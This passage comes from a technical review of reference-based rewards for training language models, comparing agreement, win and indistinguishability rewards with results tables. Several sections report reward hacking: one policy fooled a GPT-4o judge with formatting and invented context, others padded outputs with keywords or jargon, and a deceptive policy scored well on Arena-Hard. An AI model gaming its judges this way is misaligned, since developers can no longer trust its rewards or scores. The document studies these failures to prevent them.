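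### References for tasks with no single answer

Shi and colleagues tested whether references still help on such tasks. They first looked only at judging, using eleven open models as judges and five datasets in which people had picked the better of two outputs. GPT-4o, which was more capable than any of the judges, wrote a reference for most of the prompts.

The instructions for using the reference mattered about as much as the reference itself. The better prompt, RefEval, is the mixed one described earlier, in which the judge considers both quality and agreement with the reference. Another prompt, RefMatch, is closer to a pure agreement reward because the judge considers only which output is more similar to the reference in meaning and style.

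| Prompt | Reference | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt from an earlier study | None | 72.3% |
| Shi and colleagues' own prompt | None | 73.7% |
| Earlier prompt with a reference added | GPT-4o's output | 74.0% |
| RefMatch | GPT-4o's output | 77.7% |
| RefEval | GPT-4o's output | 79.1% |

Shi and colleagues put the gain at 6.8 points over the standard prompt. Compared with their own reference-free prompt, which is a fairer baseline, the gain is 5.4 points. Adding a reference to the earlier prompt without much guidance gave a gain of less than two points.

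Weak judges gained the most. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose from 61.2% with the reference-free prompt to 69.6% with RefEval, while Llama-3.1-70B's went from 85.6% to 85.9% and Qwen2.5-14B's fell by about a point. This suggests that a reference mostly supplies knowledge the judge lacks. Strong judges can benefit too if the reference is good enough. In a smaller test on deliberately misleading examples, human-edited references improved every frontier judge that Shi and colleagues tried.

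They then used the judges to train two models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a version of Qwen2.5-7B, on 60,000 instructions. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the references for about $40. The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on the references. In the second, each fine-tuned model wrote five outputs per instruction, then judged all ten pairs of them with access to the reference. The outputs with the best and worst average results became a preference pair for direct preference optimization.

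This experiment trains on preference pairs, not by GRPO. The model wrote all its outputs before the second stage began, so it had one round to learn the judge's weaknesses. A GRPO policy has many more chances to find those weaknesses because it gets new verdicts at every step.

The two benchmarks, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, use a strong model to compare each output with one from GPT-4. Higher scores are better.

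| Training | Llama, AlpacaEval | Llama, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.0 | 27.1 | 14.4 | 23.4 |
| Stage 1: imitate the references | 53.9 | 42.2 | 48.8 | 56.5 |
| Stage 2, judging without references | 67.5 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 71.8 |
| Stage 2, judging with references | 73.1 | 58.7 | 70.0 | 74.1 |
| Stage 2, separate reward model | 73.9 | 58.6 | 66.8 | 72.2 |

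Averaged over the two models, judging with references beat judging without them by 5.3 points on AlpacaEval and 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The reference-guided judge also did about as well as ArmoRM, a reward model trained on preference data. Llama did much worse when Shi and colleagues replaced the judge with ROUGE, an older measure that counts words and word pairs shared with the reference, and reached only 56.4 on AlpacaEval.

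The references helped more in the first stage than in the second. Imitating them added 29 points to Llama's AlpacaEval score and 34 to Qwen's. In the second stage, most of the improvement came from self-judging without references. Showing the judge the references contributed about an eighth to a third of the improvement, depending on the model and benchmark. For Qwen on Arena-Hard, this added 2.3 points, and the uncertainty ranges overlap. Both benchmarks also rely on AI judges, and Liu and colleagues' deceptive policy did very well on part of Arena-Hard.

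References helped both models a great deal on coding and math, where an output can be plainly right or wrong. On creative tasks, they helped Llama considerably but Qwen less. Shi and colleagues suspect that a model needs more training than their Qwen model had before it can use a reference well on an open-ended task.

A repeat of the Llama experiment used references from GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model. Judging with these references beat judging without them by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval and 16.6 on Arena-Hard. Oddly, the weaker references produced a much larger gain than the stronger ones on one benchmark and a smaller gain on the other, so the sizes of the gains are probably less reliable than their direction.

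### Splitting a reference into content and style

Calling a judge for every comparison is expensive, and Shi and colleagues needed 600,000 verdicts for one model. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini read each reference once, before training, and turn it into checks that ordinary software can run. No judge scores outputs during training, but the reward still measures agreement with the reference.

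For the content reward, the language model first lists the key points an answer should address. It then picks out short keywords from the reference for each point. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference on average. During training, the software finds those keywords in the policy's output, keeping their order and any repetitions, and computes for each key point

score = length of longest common subsequence / length of the longer keyword list

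The longest common subsequence is the longest sequence of keywords that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The content reward is the average score over all key points.

Suppose the forum regular's advice about the basil gives the keywords "dry out", "pot" and "drains", in that order. An output that contains each of them once in that order scores 3/3. An output with the advice "check that the pot drains, then let it dry out" scores 2/3, because only two of the keywords are in the reference's order. An output that repeats all three keywords four times would score 3/3 without the penalty for length, but it has twelve matches, so it scores 3/12.

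For the style reward, GPT-4o-mini writes small Python functions that check measurable features of the reference, such as its length and formatting, and gives each function a weight. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Jiang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on 10,000 prompts and averaged its scores on five instruction-following benchmarks.

| Training | Average score |
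|---|---|
| None | 9.6 |
| Imitating 10,000 references | 26.7 |
| Imitating 100,000 references | 30.5 |
| GRPO, word overlap with the reference (BLEU) | 23.8 |
| GRPO, GPT-4o-mini judging a checklist | 28.3 |
| GRPO, reward model without a reference | 28.8 |
| GRPO, content and style | 31.1 |
| GRPO, content alone | 28.3 |
| GRPO, style alone | 18.1 |
| GRPO, style plus a simple keyword count | 17.8 |

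The combined reward beat the reward model by 2.3 points. It increased the time per training step by 0.7% over random rewards, compared with 8.3% for the reward model. Its advantage over imitating ten times as many references was 0.6 points here and 1.3 for a 7-billion-parameter model, which Jiang and colleagues call substantial. The stronger result is that the reward improved the model much more than imitation did with the same 10,000 prompts.

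The method also worked alongside rule-based answer checking. A policy trained on half math problems, scored by rule, and half open-ended prompts, scored for content and style, matched the math average of a policy trained on math alone. On the open-ended benchmarks, it scored just 0.4 points lower than a policy trained on open-ended prompts alone.

In the last row of the table, the content reward was the share of the reference's keywords that appeared anywhere in the output. The policy learned to write very long outputs that covered as many keywords as possible, and it ended up slightly worse than with no content reward. A correct reference didn't prevent this, because the policy was exploiting the way the software measured agreement.

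### When a judge with the answer still gets fooled

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a run in which a model exploited an AI judge, even though a judge that reads for meaning should be harder to exploit than a keyword count. Su trained four models with GRPO, each under four mixtures of rewards, for sixteen runs in total. For one of the rewards, GPT-4o compared the model's answers to factual questions from HotpotQA with the known answers, using a long grading prompt that OpenAI had written for another question set, SimpleQA.

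When Qwen3-4B was trained on HotpotQA alone, the judge's pass rate on SimpleQA, which was not part of the training, jumped from about 5% to about 95% after about 400 steps. Su checked a fixed sample of 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training. GPT-4o passed 47 of the answers (31.3%), although only 6.7% of the 150 contained the reference answer or its significant words. About 40 of the 47 contained neither. Su doesn't explain why the pass rate was so much lower in this sample than on the training curve.

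Searching for the reference's words is a crude test because it can miss a correct paraphrase, but its result was close to the judge's before training, when 8.0% of the model's answers contained the reference and 5.3% passed. Training raised the pass rate sixfold, while the share containing the reference fell slightly. On HotpotQA itself, the judge passed 50.7% of answers and 16.0% contained the reference. Random variation in the judge can't explain the gap either. Su had GPT-4o mark the same SimpleQA answers five times, and the pass rate stayed between 32% and 34%.

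The policy had learned to write longer answers with headings, bold text and bullet points, and it often added a section of invented "key context". To test whether this style was responsible, Su asked GPT-4o to reformat answers from several models in a similar way without changing their content, and then to mark them again. A second test used a stronger model for the reformatting.

| Model and questions | Original answers passed | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by the stronger model |
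|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, SimpleQA | 5.3% | 17.3% | 20.0% |
| Hacking policy, SimpleQA | 31.3% | 41.3% | 30.0% |
| Untrained, HotpotQA | 24.0% | 31.3% | 36.0% |
| Hacking policy, HotpotQA | 50.7% | 46.7% | 45.3% |

Reformatting raised the untrained model's pass rate in every test, by 7 to 15 points. The hacking policy lost points in three of the four tests, as one would expect if its answers already had the style the judge favoured, but it gained ten in the other. Su treats the result as proof that formatting biases the judge. It is good evidence, but Su doesn't report how many answers contained the reference answer after reformatting. A capable model told only to tidy an answer might also correct it, which could explain some of the gain.

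Su then replaced the long grading prompt, which included worked examples and rules for special cases, with a five-line prompt. The judge must now say in one word whether the predicted answer is semantically equivalent to the known one. Su has since trained many more models and seen no further hacking.

The comparison is uncontrolled because Su changed the prompt, the randomness of the judge's replies and the set of possible verdicts together, and doesn't report repeating the failed run under both judges. The original problem was also rare. If the old judge led to hacking in one run out of sixteen, there would still be a 28% chance of seeing none in twenty more runs with that judge. The shorter prompt may well be better, since it gives the judge less to do besides compare two answers, but nobody has isolated its effect.

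A reference doesn't prevent hacking by itself. The judge still has to find the answer in the output and compare it correctly with the reference, and the policy can learn to interfere with either step. Some judges accept answers with no content even when they have a reference, as a later section describes.

### Good answers that differ from the reference

An agreement reward can also fail without hacking, because it marks down good answers that differ from the reference, such as reply B in the basil example. RefEval's rule against extra content would also encourage a judge to mark down reply B. The problem is especially serious for Wang and colleagues' agreement reward, which compares a simulated forum user's reply with a single real one.

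The penalty grows as the comparison becomes more literal. Under the keyword method, reply C ("yeah you're drowning it lol. skip a week") would earn nothing for content, because it shares no keywords with the regular's reply. A judge would at least detect that both replies give overwatering as the cause. The BLEU results fit this pattern, since rewarding word overlap left Qwen2.5-3B 2.9 points behind a model that had simply imitated the same number of references.

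A developer can reduce the penalty by using several references. Jiang and colleagues used three per prompt and took the best match for each key point, so an output could follow one reference on the cause of a problem and another on the remedy. This raised the average score only from 30.7 to 31.1. Perhaps the keywords already allowed enough freedom, or the three references were too similar to add much.

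They also checked whether the policy's outputs had become less varied. They sampled five outputs per prompt and used Self-BLEU to measure how much wording the outputs shared. A lower score means more variety. The content-and-style policy scored 24.0 and the policy trained with a reward model scored 23.9, so their wording was about equally varied. But five differently worded outputs can all make the same points, so the test can't show whether the policy has stopped giving good answers that none of the references contain.

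### When the reference is wrong

References sometimes contain mistakes. Krumdick and colleagues checked the GPT-4-written references for MT-Bench's 40 math and reasoning questions and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A developer who has a model write thousands of references, as both Shi and Jiang did, should probably expect some such errors on hard questions.

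To see how much harm such errors do, Krumdick and colleagues had people change the correct references to reach the wrong answer while keeping their style. They then compared several kinds of reference on questions that GPT-4o could answer. The figures show agreement with the experts, averaged over all five judges.

| Reference | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Human-written, correct | 0.69 |
| Written by GPT-4o, checked by people | 0.61 |
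| From an unrelated question | 0.50 |
| None | 0.46 |
| Human-edited to be wrong | 0.21 |

A subtly wrong reference was much worse than no reference. An unrelated one did no harm, presumably because the judges could detect that it was irrelevant. When given a subtly wrong reference, judges mostly erred by rejecting correct answers, since those answers disagreed with it. In training, this would push the policy away from correct answers whenever another output in the group made the same mistake as the reference and received credit for it.

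Krumdick and colleagues saw some cases in which a judge identified the reference as wrong and accepted the correct answer. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied this behaviour in thirteen judges. The study used factual questions from four datasets and replaced each correct reference with a wrong one. Each judge then had to mark two answers, one matching the new reference and one giving the original answer. Its instructions were to go by the reference, so it should have accepted the first and rejected the second.

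On science questions with a randomly chosen wrong reference, GPT-4o's accuracy at this task fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across judges, most of the lost accuracy came from rejecting answers that matched the reference. A judge that always rejected both answers would score 50%, so GPT-4o may have been doing roughly that. If so, a wildly wrong reference would mostly waste the prompt under GRPO, since every output would get a reward of zero.

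Plausible errors are more dangerous, and a model writing references is also likely to make them. When Lee and colleagues replaced the science answers with believable alternatives, GPT-4o's accuracy at following the reference fell only to 77.1%. GPT-5's accuracy fell by less than three points on any dataset with either kind of error. That makes GPT-5 the better judge if the references are correct, but it would also more often reward answers that repeat a reference's mistake.

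The other judges tended to overrule the reference on well-known, stable facts and defer to it on facts that change quickly. This is sensible when the reference is wrong, but when the reference is right and the judge confidently believes something false, that belief affects the reward, which a reference is supposed to prevent. A firmer instruction to follow the reference only reduced the drop in GPT-4o's accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1, and asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2.

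Krumdick and colleagues recommend that people at least verify every reference. Their results suggest that people needn't write the references, since GPT-4o's answers, once checked, helped the judges nearly as much as human-written ones. Checking still takes expertise, and on the hardest questions it may take almost as long as writing an answer.

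## Scoring whether the output beats the reference

Unlike an agreement reward, a win reward encourages the policy to improve on the reference, which is why it favoured reply B in the basil example. The reference doesn't have to be particularly good, because it only sets the level that the policy has to exceed, and the policy can go well past it.

### The case for comparing

People often find it easier to say which of two essays is better than to decide whether one deserves a 7 or an 8. In *SERL*, Ou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) expect the same of language models. They call this a widely recognized principle but don't test it.

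A judge that grades one text at a time may also give most decent texts the same high mark. *QUEST* (2026), which trains agents to write research reports, began with a judge that marked each criterion as not satisfied, partly satisfied or satisfied. About half of the scores were close to the maximum, so they hardly separated good reports from poor ones. The developers suspect that the judge was generous because it had nothing to compare a report with. Under GRPO, identical marks provide no training signal, and if the marks differ slightly, dividing by their standard deviation magnifies differences that may be only noise.

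In *Writing-RL*, Lei, Li and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence from training. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter writing model with each kind of reward. On WritingBench, a benchmark of long-form writing, the model scored 83.7 before this training, 84.5 after training with a judge that graded each output alone, and 87.0 after training with a judge that compared each output with a reference. Repeated evaluations varied by only about 0.2 points, so benchmark noise is unlikely to explain the difference. But only the comparing judge saw a reference, so some of the gain could come from the information in it. A judge that graded the output with the reference in view might have produced as large a gain.

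### When the reference cancels out

Comparing two texts takes less compute if the judge scores each one separately and the reward is the difference between the scores. Under GRPO, however, the reference then has no effect on training, even though the reward looks like a win reward.

Call the reference's score b. For a given prompt, b is the same number whichever output the policy writes. Subtracting b from every reward in the group also lowers the group mean by b, so

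(score − b) − (group mean − b) = score − group mean

The standard deviation doesn't change either, so every advantage is exactly what it would have been with an actor-only reward.

Methods that don't use a group mean give a similar result on average. They move the policy in the direction given by the average of reward × ∇ log π(output), where π(output) is the probability of the output under the policy and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. Subtracting b from the reward removes this from the average:

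b × Σ π(output) × ∇ log π(output) = b × Σ ∇π(output) = b × ∇1 = 0

The sums run over all possible outputs. Their probabilities always add up to 1, so any change that makes some outputs more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Each real update relies on a few sampled outputs, so subtracting b can still affect noise. A well-chosen b makes the updates less erratic. But if the judge rescores the reference for each output and gives it a different score each time, the differences add noise but no information to the advantages.

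Suppose the judge gives four outputs scores of 8, 7, 5 and 4, and gives the reference 6. Subtracting the reference's score gives rewards of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Their mean is 0 and their standard deviation is 1.58, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26. If the reference scores 9 instead, the rewards become −1, −2, −4 and −5, but the advantages stay the same.

Now suppose the developer gives a reward of 1 for beating the reference and 0 for losing to it. If the reference scores 6, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. The policy can no longer learn that the output scoring 8 was better than the one scoring 7. If the reference scores 9, every output loses, and if it scores 3, every output wins. Either way, all four advantages are zero, even though the outputs differ as much as before. A reference scoring 7.5 would give the best output an advantage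 of +1.73 and the other three −0.58. So the reference's score determines which difference in quality the policy learns from, if any.

The reference matters in this example because the reward depends on whether the difference crosses a threshold. It would also matter if the reward capped the difference or levelled off as the difference grew, or if the judge read both texts together, because the output would then have no fixed score of its own. For example, a judge reading reply C next to the regular's reply about basil would easily see that C doesn't mention drainage, but it might not notice if the reference didn't mention drainage either. In *ArenaRL* (2026), which trains agents on open-ended tasks, the judge reads two attempts together and scores each separately, but each score can still depend on the other attempt.

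### Subtracting a baseline in practice

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, used plain subtraction and reported clear gains. They trained with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older method that uses a second network, the value network, instead of GRPO's group mean. Before training, they sampled up to five responses to each prompt from the starting model and scored them with a reward model. During training, they subtracted the average of those scores from the reward.

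On prompts that test harmlessness, the new policy won 32.4% of comparisons with an ordinary PPO policy, lost 14.7%, and tied the rest. GPT-4 judged these comparisons, and people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or called a tie. A separate reward model rated the new policy's answers higher 54.4% of the time on general dialogue and 51.8% of the time on a safety dataset. On summaries of Reddit posts, it rated them higher at least 74% of the time.

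Subtracting a baseline shouldn't by itself change the average update, so the gains may come from lower noise. The value network has to learn which prompts tend to earn high rewards, and the subtraction leaves it less to learn. Results on helpfulness prompts give this some support: the policy's margin over PPO (wins minus losses) was 2.9 points with one baseline response and 18.5 with five. Harmlessness prompts showed no steady trend, and each of these tests used only about a hundred prompts.

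A rescaling step may also account for part of the improvement. Shen and colleagues point out that subtracting from the reward makes it smaller, which is comparable to lowering the learning rate, so they multiplied the result by the ratio of two running averages to restore its original scale. This changes the size of the updates over the course of training. Whatever the explanation, a developer who uses GRPO has little to gain from this method, because the group mean already serves as the baseline.

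### Rewards that level off above the reference

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, explain why a curve needs a reference. Many reward models follow the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which

probability that people prefer A to B = σ(score of A − score of B)

and σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z). It rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal. Only differences between scores mean anything in this model, since adding ten to every score for a prompt leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. A curve applied to the raw score would treat those ten points as an improvement in quality. Subtracting a reference's score first removes the problem.

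Their reward is log σ(score − reference score). It rises almost linearly while the score is well below the reference score, then quickly levels off above it. People would hardly notice the difference between an output that would beat the reference 99% of the time and one that would beat it 99.9% of the time, but training on raw scores can multiply the second output's probability relative to the first's by ten. With the transformed reward, the factor is only 1.01.

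The reference can be a threshold score rather than a specific response. For helpfulness, Wang, Nagpal and colleagues sampled 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and set the threshold at the 85th percentile of their scores. For harmlessness, they used variations on "I can't answer that" as the reference. In PPO training, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw score for the same amount of drift from the starting model.

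Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, left out the logarithm and used σ(score − reference score). This is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the output beats the reference, so it is effectively a win reward with graded values. They trained the small model Gemma2-2B with PPO under several rewards. The table gives each policy's length-adjusted win rate against the starting model on AlpacaEval.

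| Reward | Win rate after one pass through the data |
|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Log-sigmoid, centred on a reference | 47.6% |
| Score from an average of five reward models | 60.7% |
| Score rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, centred on a reference | 70.8% |

The raw score led to severe reward hacking, and some of the policy's answers were strings of technical terms with little meaning. But the rescaled score, which uses no reference, came within four points of the sigmoid after one pass, so most of the benefit at that stage probably came from keeping rewards within bounds. The sigmoid held up better in a second pass, when the rescaled score's win rate fell. A sigmoid without a reference also did substantially worse than one with a reference, and a single reference response worked about as well as ten.

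Under GRPO, the gains were smaller and mixed. With Llama-3.1-8B, the raw score's win rate fell from about 0.68 to 0.52 during training, while the sigmoid's ended near 0.62. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the raw score finished slightly ahead, at 0.84 against 0.81. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the sigmoid's benefit under PPO to the value network, which large rewards can destabilize and which GRPO doesn't have.

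Another possible reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. This partly undoes the effect of the sigmoid, which is supposed to weaken training once outputs are well above the reference. The table shows the advantages for the outputs that scored 8, 7, 5 and 4.

| Reward | Reference | 8 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score minus reference | Any | +1.26 | +0.63 | −0.63 | −1.26 |
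| Win or lose | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Win or lose | 6 | +1.00 | +1.00 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Win or lose | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sigmoid | 9 | +1.57 | +0.15 | −0.81 | −0.92 |
| Sigmoid | 6 | +1.21 | +0.73 | −0.73 | −1.21 |
| Sigmoid | 3 | +0.92 | +0.81 | −0.15 | −1.57 |

With the reference at 3, the sigmoid rewards are 0.993, 0.982, 0.881 and 0.731. The best two differ by only 0.011, but their advantages differ by 0.107, more than nine times as much. Differences are magnified more when the policy is far ahead of the reference. Reward models have no lowest score, so the reference could be at −2. The four rewards would then all lie between 0.997 and 1, yet the advantages would be +0.86, +0.78, −0.02 and −1.62. The sigmoid still changes the shape of the signal, since the outputs scoring 8 and 7 get nearly equal advantages, but it can't make the group's updates small. It can in versions of GRPO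 that don't divide by the group's standard deviation, such as a baseline in *MatrixReward* (2026).

### Training a writer to beat other writers

Lei and colleagues had the judge, Qwen-Plus, read the writing task, the reference and the policy's output together, so their reference doesn't cancel. The reward is 1 if the output wins, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it loses. The policy's output always comes second. Judges often favour the first text, so this order is meant to push the policy to produce better writing. Keeping the order fixed also halves the number of comparisons, because the judge doesn't repeat each one with the order swapped. In a separate test, Qwen-Plus agreed with human judges 75% of the time.

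Each task had several possible references. One was the policy's own response from before training, and the others came from Qwen-Plus, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. A different judge graded each response alone, and the researchers used the grades to sort the references from weakest to strongest. The grades also helped them select 3,000 tasks on which the best reference was furthest ahead of the policy. The method therefore still relies on absolute grades, although only for ordering references and selecting tasks. In a smaller experiment, selecting tasks this way raised the WritingBench score from 85.9 to 87.0.

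At the start of training, the judge compares the policy's output on each task with the weakest reference for that task. If the output wins, the next stronger reference is used the next time that task comes up. After a tie or a loss, the reference stays the same. Training never returns to a weaker reference, so one lucky win can permanently raise the standard for that task.

The table shows scores for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on three writing benchmarks, with two of the models that wrote references at the bottom.

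| Model | WritingBench | Creative-Writing-Bench | LongBench-Write | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 83.7 | 70.2 | 92.6 | 82.2 |
| Imitating the references | 84.2 | 68.9 | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| Win reward, no schedule | 86.5 | 71.5 | 92.3 | 83.4 |
| Win reward, two fixed stages | 86.4 | 72.8 | 92.3 | 83.8 |
| Win reward, reference rises after each win | 87.2 | 73.2 | 93.1 | 84.5 |
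| Qwen-Plus | 77.6 | 76.8 | 95.4 | 83.3 |
| GPT-4o | 83.4 | 80.5 | 92.9 | 85.6 |

Training the model to imitate the references did not improve its average score, while training it to beat them raised the score by 2.3 points. The model had already been fine-tuned on writing, so it may have had little left to gain from more examples. The win reward without any schedule produced about half of the improvement. Adding the schedule produced the other half, roughly one point, which is somewhat more than the variation between repeated evaluations.

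It is less clear whether the policy surpassed its references. Its average score is above Qwen-Plus's and below GPT-4o's. It beat both on WritingBench, but it already did so before training with the win reward, probably because its earlier fine-tuning used WritingBench's own training set. It was still behind both on the creative-writing benchmark. These results show that a win reward can improve a policy more than imitation does, but they don't clearly show that the policy can overtake the models it learned from.

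The gains remained when Lei and colleagues changed other parts of the method. GRPO's average was within 0.02 points of PPO's, and replacing Qwen-Plus with DeepSeek-V3 as the judge gave 84.3. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 84.0 to 87.3, and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model from 86.0 to 88.5. People who compared outputs for 100 tasks also preferred the new models more often than their fine-tuned competitors. Unexpectedly, the 7-billion-parameter model's score on LongBench v2, which asks questions about very long documents, rose from 27.6 to 31.8, although none of its training tasks involved long inputs.

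Preparing the references cost about $609 in fees, and each training run then needed about $54 of judging.

### How strong the reference should be

Lei and colleagues also trained the model with fixed references of different strengths and measured the results on WritingBench.

| Reference | Score |
|---|---|
| No training with a win reward | 83.71 |
| The policy's own earlier output | 86.80 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 |
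| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 |
| The best available for each task | 82.51 |

The paper concludes that weak references are harmful because the policy soon wins nearly every comparison and stops learning. The rewards may well have saturated in this way, but using the policy's own earlier output as the reference gave a final score only 0.18 below that of the best choice, which is within the noise. Saturation might lower the score more in a longer run. The evidence against very strong references is better, since training with them left the model worse than before training.

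*QUEST* had the same trouble with a strong reference. After their earlier scoring gave inflated marks, its developers compared each report with one from a teacher model, again giving a reward of 1, 0.5 or 0. The policy's reports lost nearly every time, and the developers found the rewards unusable for training.

The signal disappears as the policy's win rate against the reference approaches 0% or 100%, because fewer groups contain both wins and losses. With groups of four and no ties, 87.5% of groups contain both if the policy wins half the time, but only about 8% do if it wins 2% or 98% of the time.

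This explains why a policy might learn slowly from a strong reference, but not why it would get worse. Lei and colleagues say that sparse rewards destabilize training. Judge errors could add to the problem. Suppose the judge picks the wrong text 10% of the time. If the policy's output is better half the time, 10% of the wins the judge records are mistakes. If the output is better only 2% of the time, the judge records wins for 0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6% of outputs, and 84% of the wins the policy learns from are mistakes.

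A reference about as good as the policy's own outputs avoids both extremes. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) gives similar advice for evaluation, where researchers often rank many models by comparing each with one common model. It recommends a common model of middling quality over a very strong or very weak one, and finds that this choice can affect the ranking's reliability about as much as the choice of judge. In training, the policy also improves, so a reference that suits it at the start may be too weak later. *Writing-RL* addresses this by using stronger references as training progresses.

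The log-sigmoid reward is another way to handle a reference that is too strong. It is nearly linear for outputs that score below the reference, so outputs that all fall short still get clearly different rewards. For outputs scoring 8, 7, 5 and 4 against a reference at 9, the advantages are +1.23, +0.67, −0.61 and −1.29, close to those from plain subtraction. But the judge has to score each text separately, which loses any benefit of reading the two side by side.

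### Comparing the policy's outputs with one another

Ou and colleagues avoid choosing a reference by comparing the policy's outputs with each other. Their policy, Qwen3-8B, writes four outputs for each prompt and also acts as the judge. It compares each of the six pairs four times, swapping the order in half of the comparisons. Each output's reward is based on how many comparisons it wins.

If the judge always prefers the higher-scoring text, outputs scoring 8, 7, 5 and 4 beat three, two, one and none of the others. Their advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34, so the policy learns that the output scoring 8 is better than the one scoring 7. Each output also faces stronger competitors as the policy improves, so no schedule is needed to raise the difficulty. Judging the group this way takes 24 verdicts, whereas comparing each output once with an outside reference would take four.

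The method adds two things to the basic win count. The first is a control on length. A comparison counts only if the two outputs differ in length by less than about 20%, and a win by the shorter output gets a larger reward. Without this control, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few iterations; with it, the average was about 600. The second addition rewards the model for how well it judges. A verdict scores 1 if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four outputs and −1 if it contradicts that ranking.

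After a few dozen training steps, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4% to 59.9%. GPT-4o preferred the trained model's summaries to the original model's 62.8% of the time, and its stories 61.5% of the time. Without the reward for judging, the AlpacaEval win rate reached only 54.5%. Without the swapped order, it reached 54.0%, and the judge began to favor whichever text came second.

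Ou and colleagues also trained a summarizer with an agreement reward, which measured word overlap with human-written summaries. GPT-4o preferred the win-count policy's summaries 99.2% of the time. The agreement policy's summaries were about a fifth as long, probably because it had learned to match the short human ones. Ou and colleagues suggest that poor human summaries or reward hacking caused the gap. The comparison is weak evidence about agreement rewards from a capable judge, since counting shared words is a crude measure.

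The reward for judging encourages consistency, even when the judgments are inaccurate. A judge that always preferred the more formal text would produce a perfectly consistent ranking and earn the maximum reward. The policy would then learn to write formally, and since the policy and the judge are the same model, no outside judgment would correct it during training. The reward curve wouldn't show the problem either, because every comparison produces one win and one loss. Before the adjustment for length, the group's average reward is therefore the same regardless of the outputs' quality.

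For the same reason, the best of four bad outputs gets as large an advantage as the best of four excellent ones. Outputs scoring 2.3, 2.2, 2.1 and 2.0 would produce the same advantages as 8, 7, 5 and 4. If the four bad outputs were instead scored against an outside reference and all lost, the policy would learn nothing from them. The prompt would be wasted, but a bad answer wouldn't be reinforced just because the others were slightly worse.

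Comparing fewer pairs takes less computation but makes the reward depend on which outputs happen to be paired. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) splits each group into random pairs, drops any ties and gives the shortest winners the highest reward. With four outputs, that takes two comparisons instead of six. But suppose the outputs score 8, 7, 5 and 4. A third of the time, the 8 is paired with the 7 and the 5 with the 4, so the output scoring 7 counts as a loser and the one scoring 5 as a winner.

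*Open Rubric System* (2026) adds an absolute standard to its comparisons. In addition to a score from comparing outputs against a rubric, each output gains a point for every checkable requirement it meets and loses one for every requirement it breaks, and a weight sets how much these points count. The points help when some outputs meet a requirement and others don't. But under ordinary GRPO, if every output breaks a requirement, all the rewards fall by the same amount and the penalty cancels out, as a subtracted reference does.

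## Rewarding outputs the judge cannot tell from the reference

A win reward keeps pushing the policy to beat its reference, which is a problem when the policy is supposed to stand in for a person. For example, developers train and test assistants with simulated users, and a simulated user who asks clearer questions than real people do could make an assistant look better than it is. An agreement reward ties the policy too closely to the one thing a person happened to write. An indistinguishability reward only requires the output to be something the reference's source could have written.

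Suppose a forum regular would agree with a certain post 60% of the time and disagree 40%, and the dataset contains one of their replies, drawn at random. An agreement reward gives the policy 1 when it takes the same side as that reply and 0 otherwise. A policy that agrees 60% of the time, as the regular does, gets an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a policy that always agrees gets 0.6. Training therefore pushes the policy away from how the regular behaves. A judge that accepts both reactions as plausible for this person would give both policies the same reward.

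Giving equally plausible outputs the same reward encourages the policy to produce plausible outputs, but it doesn't make each kind occur as often as it should. For example, a judge that sees one reply at a time can't detect that the policy always agrees, so the policy could lose its variety without losing any reward.

### Imitating one person

Turing-RL, a method from Wang and colleagues, trains a model to simulate particular people. Their Reddit dataset and their dataset of chatbot conversations each cover nearly 1,300 people. The policy, Qwen3-8B, receives a few of the person's earlier conversations and a short description of their habits written by another model. It first learns to imitate real replies, and is then trained with GRPO on conversations from a different group of people. In the GRPO stage, the policy generates four outputs per context, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B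 judges them.

The judge scores the real reply and the policy's output separately, then uses the difference between the two scores to set the rating from 1 to 7. Each text can earn up to one point for responding to a plausible part of the conversation, one for having an aim the person might have had, and one for matching the person's style and length. The judge then subtracts penalties for copying, speaking from the wrong role, attacking a claim nobody made, and sounding like a chatbot. A difference of less than 0.25 gives a 4, which means "cannot tell", and a 7 requires the policy's output to lead by at least 2 points out of 3.

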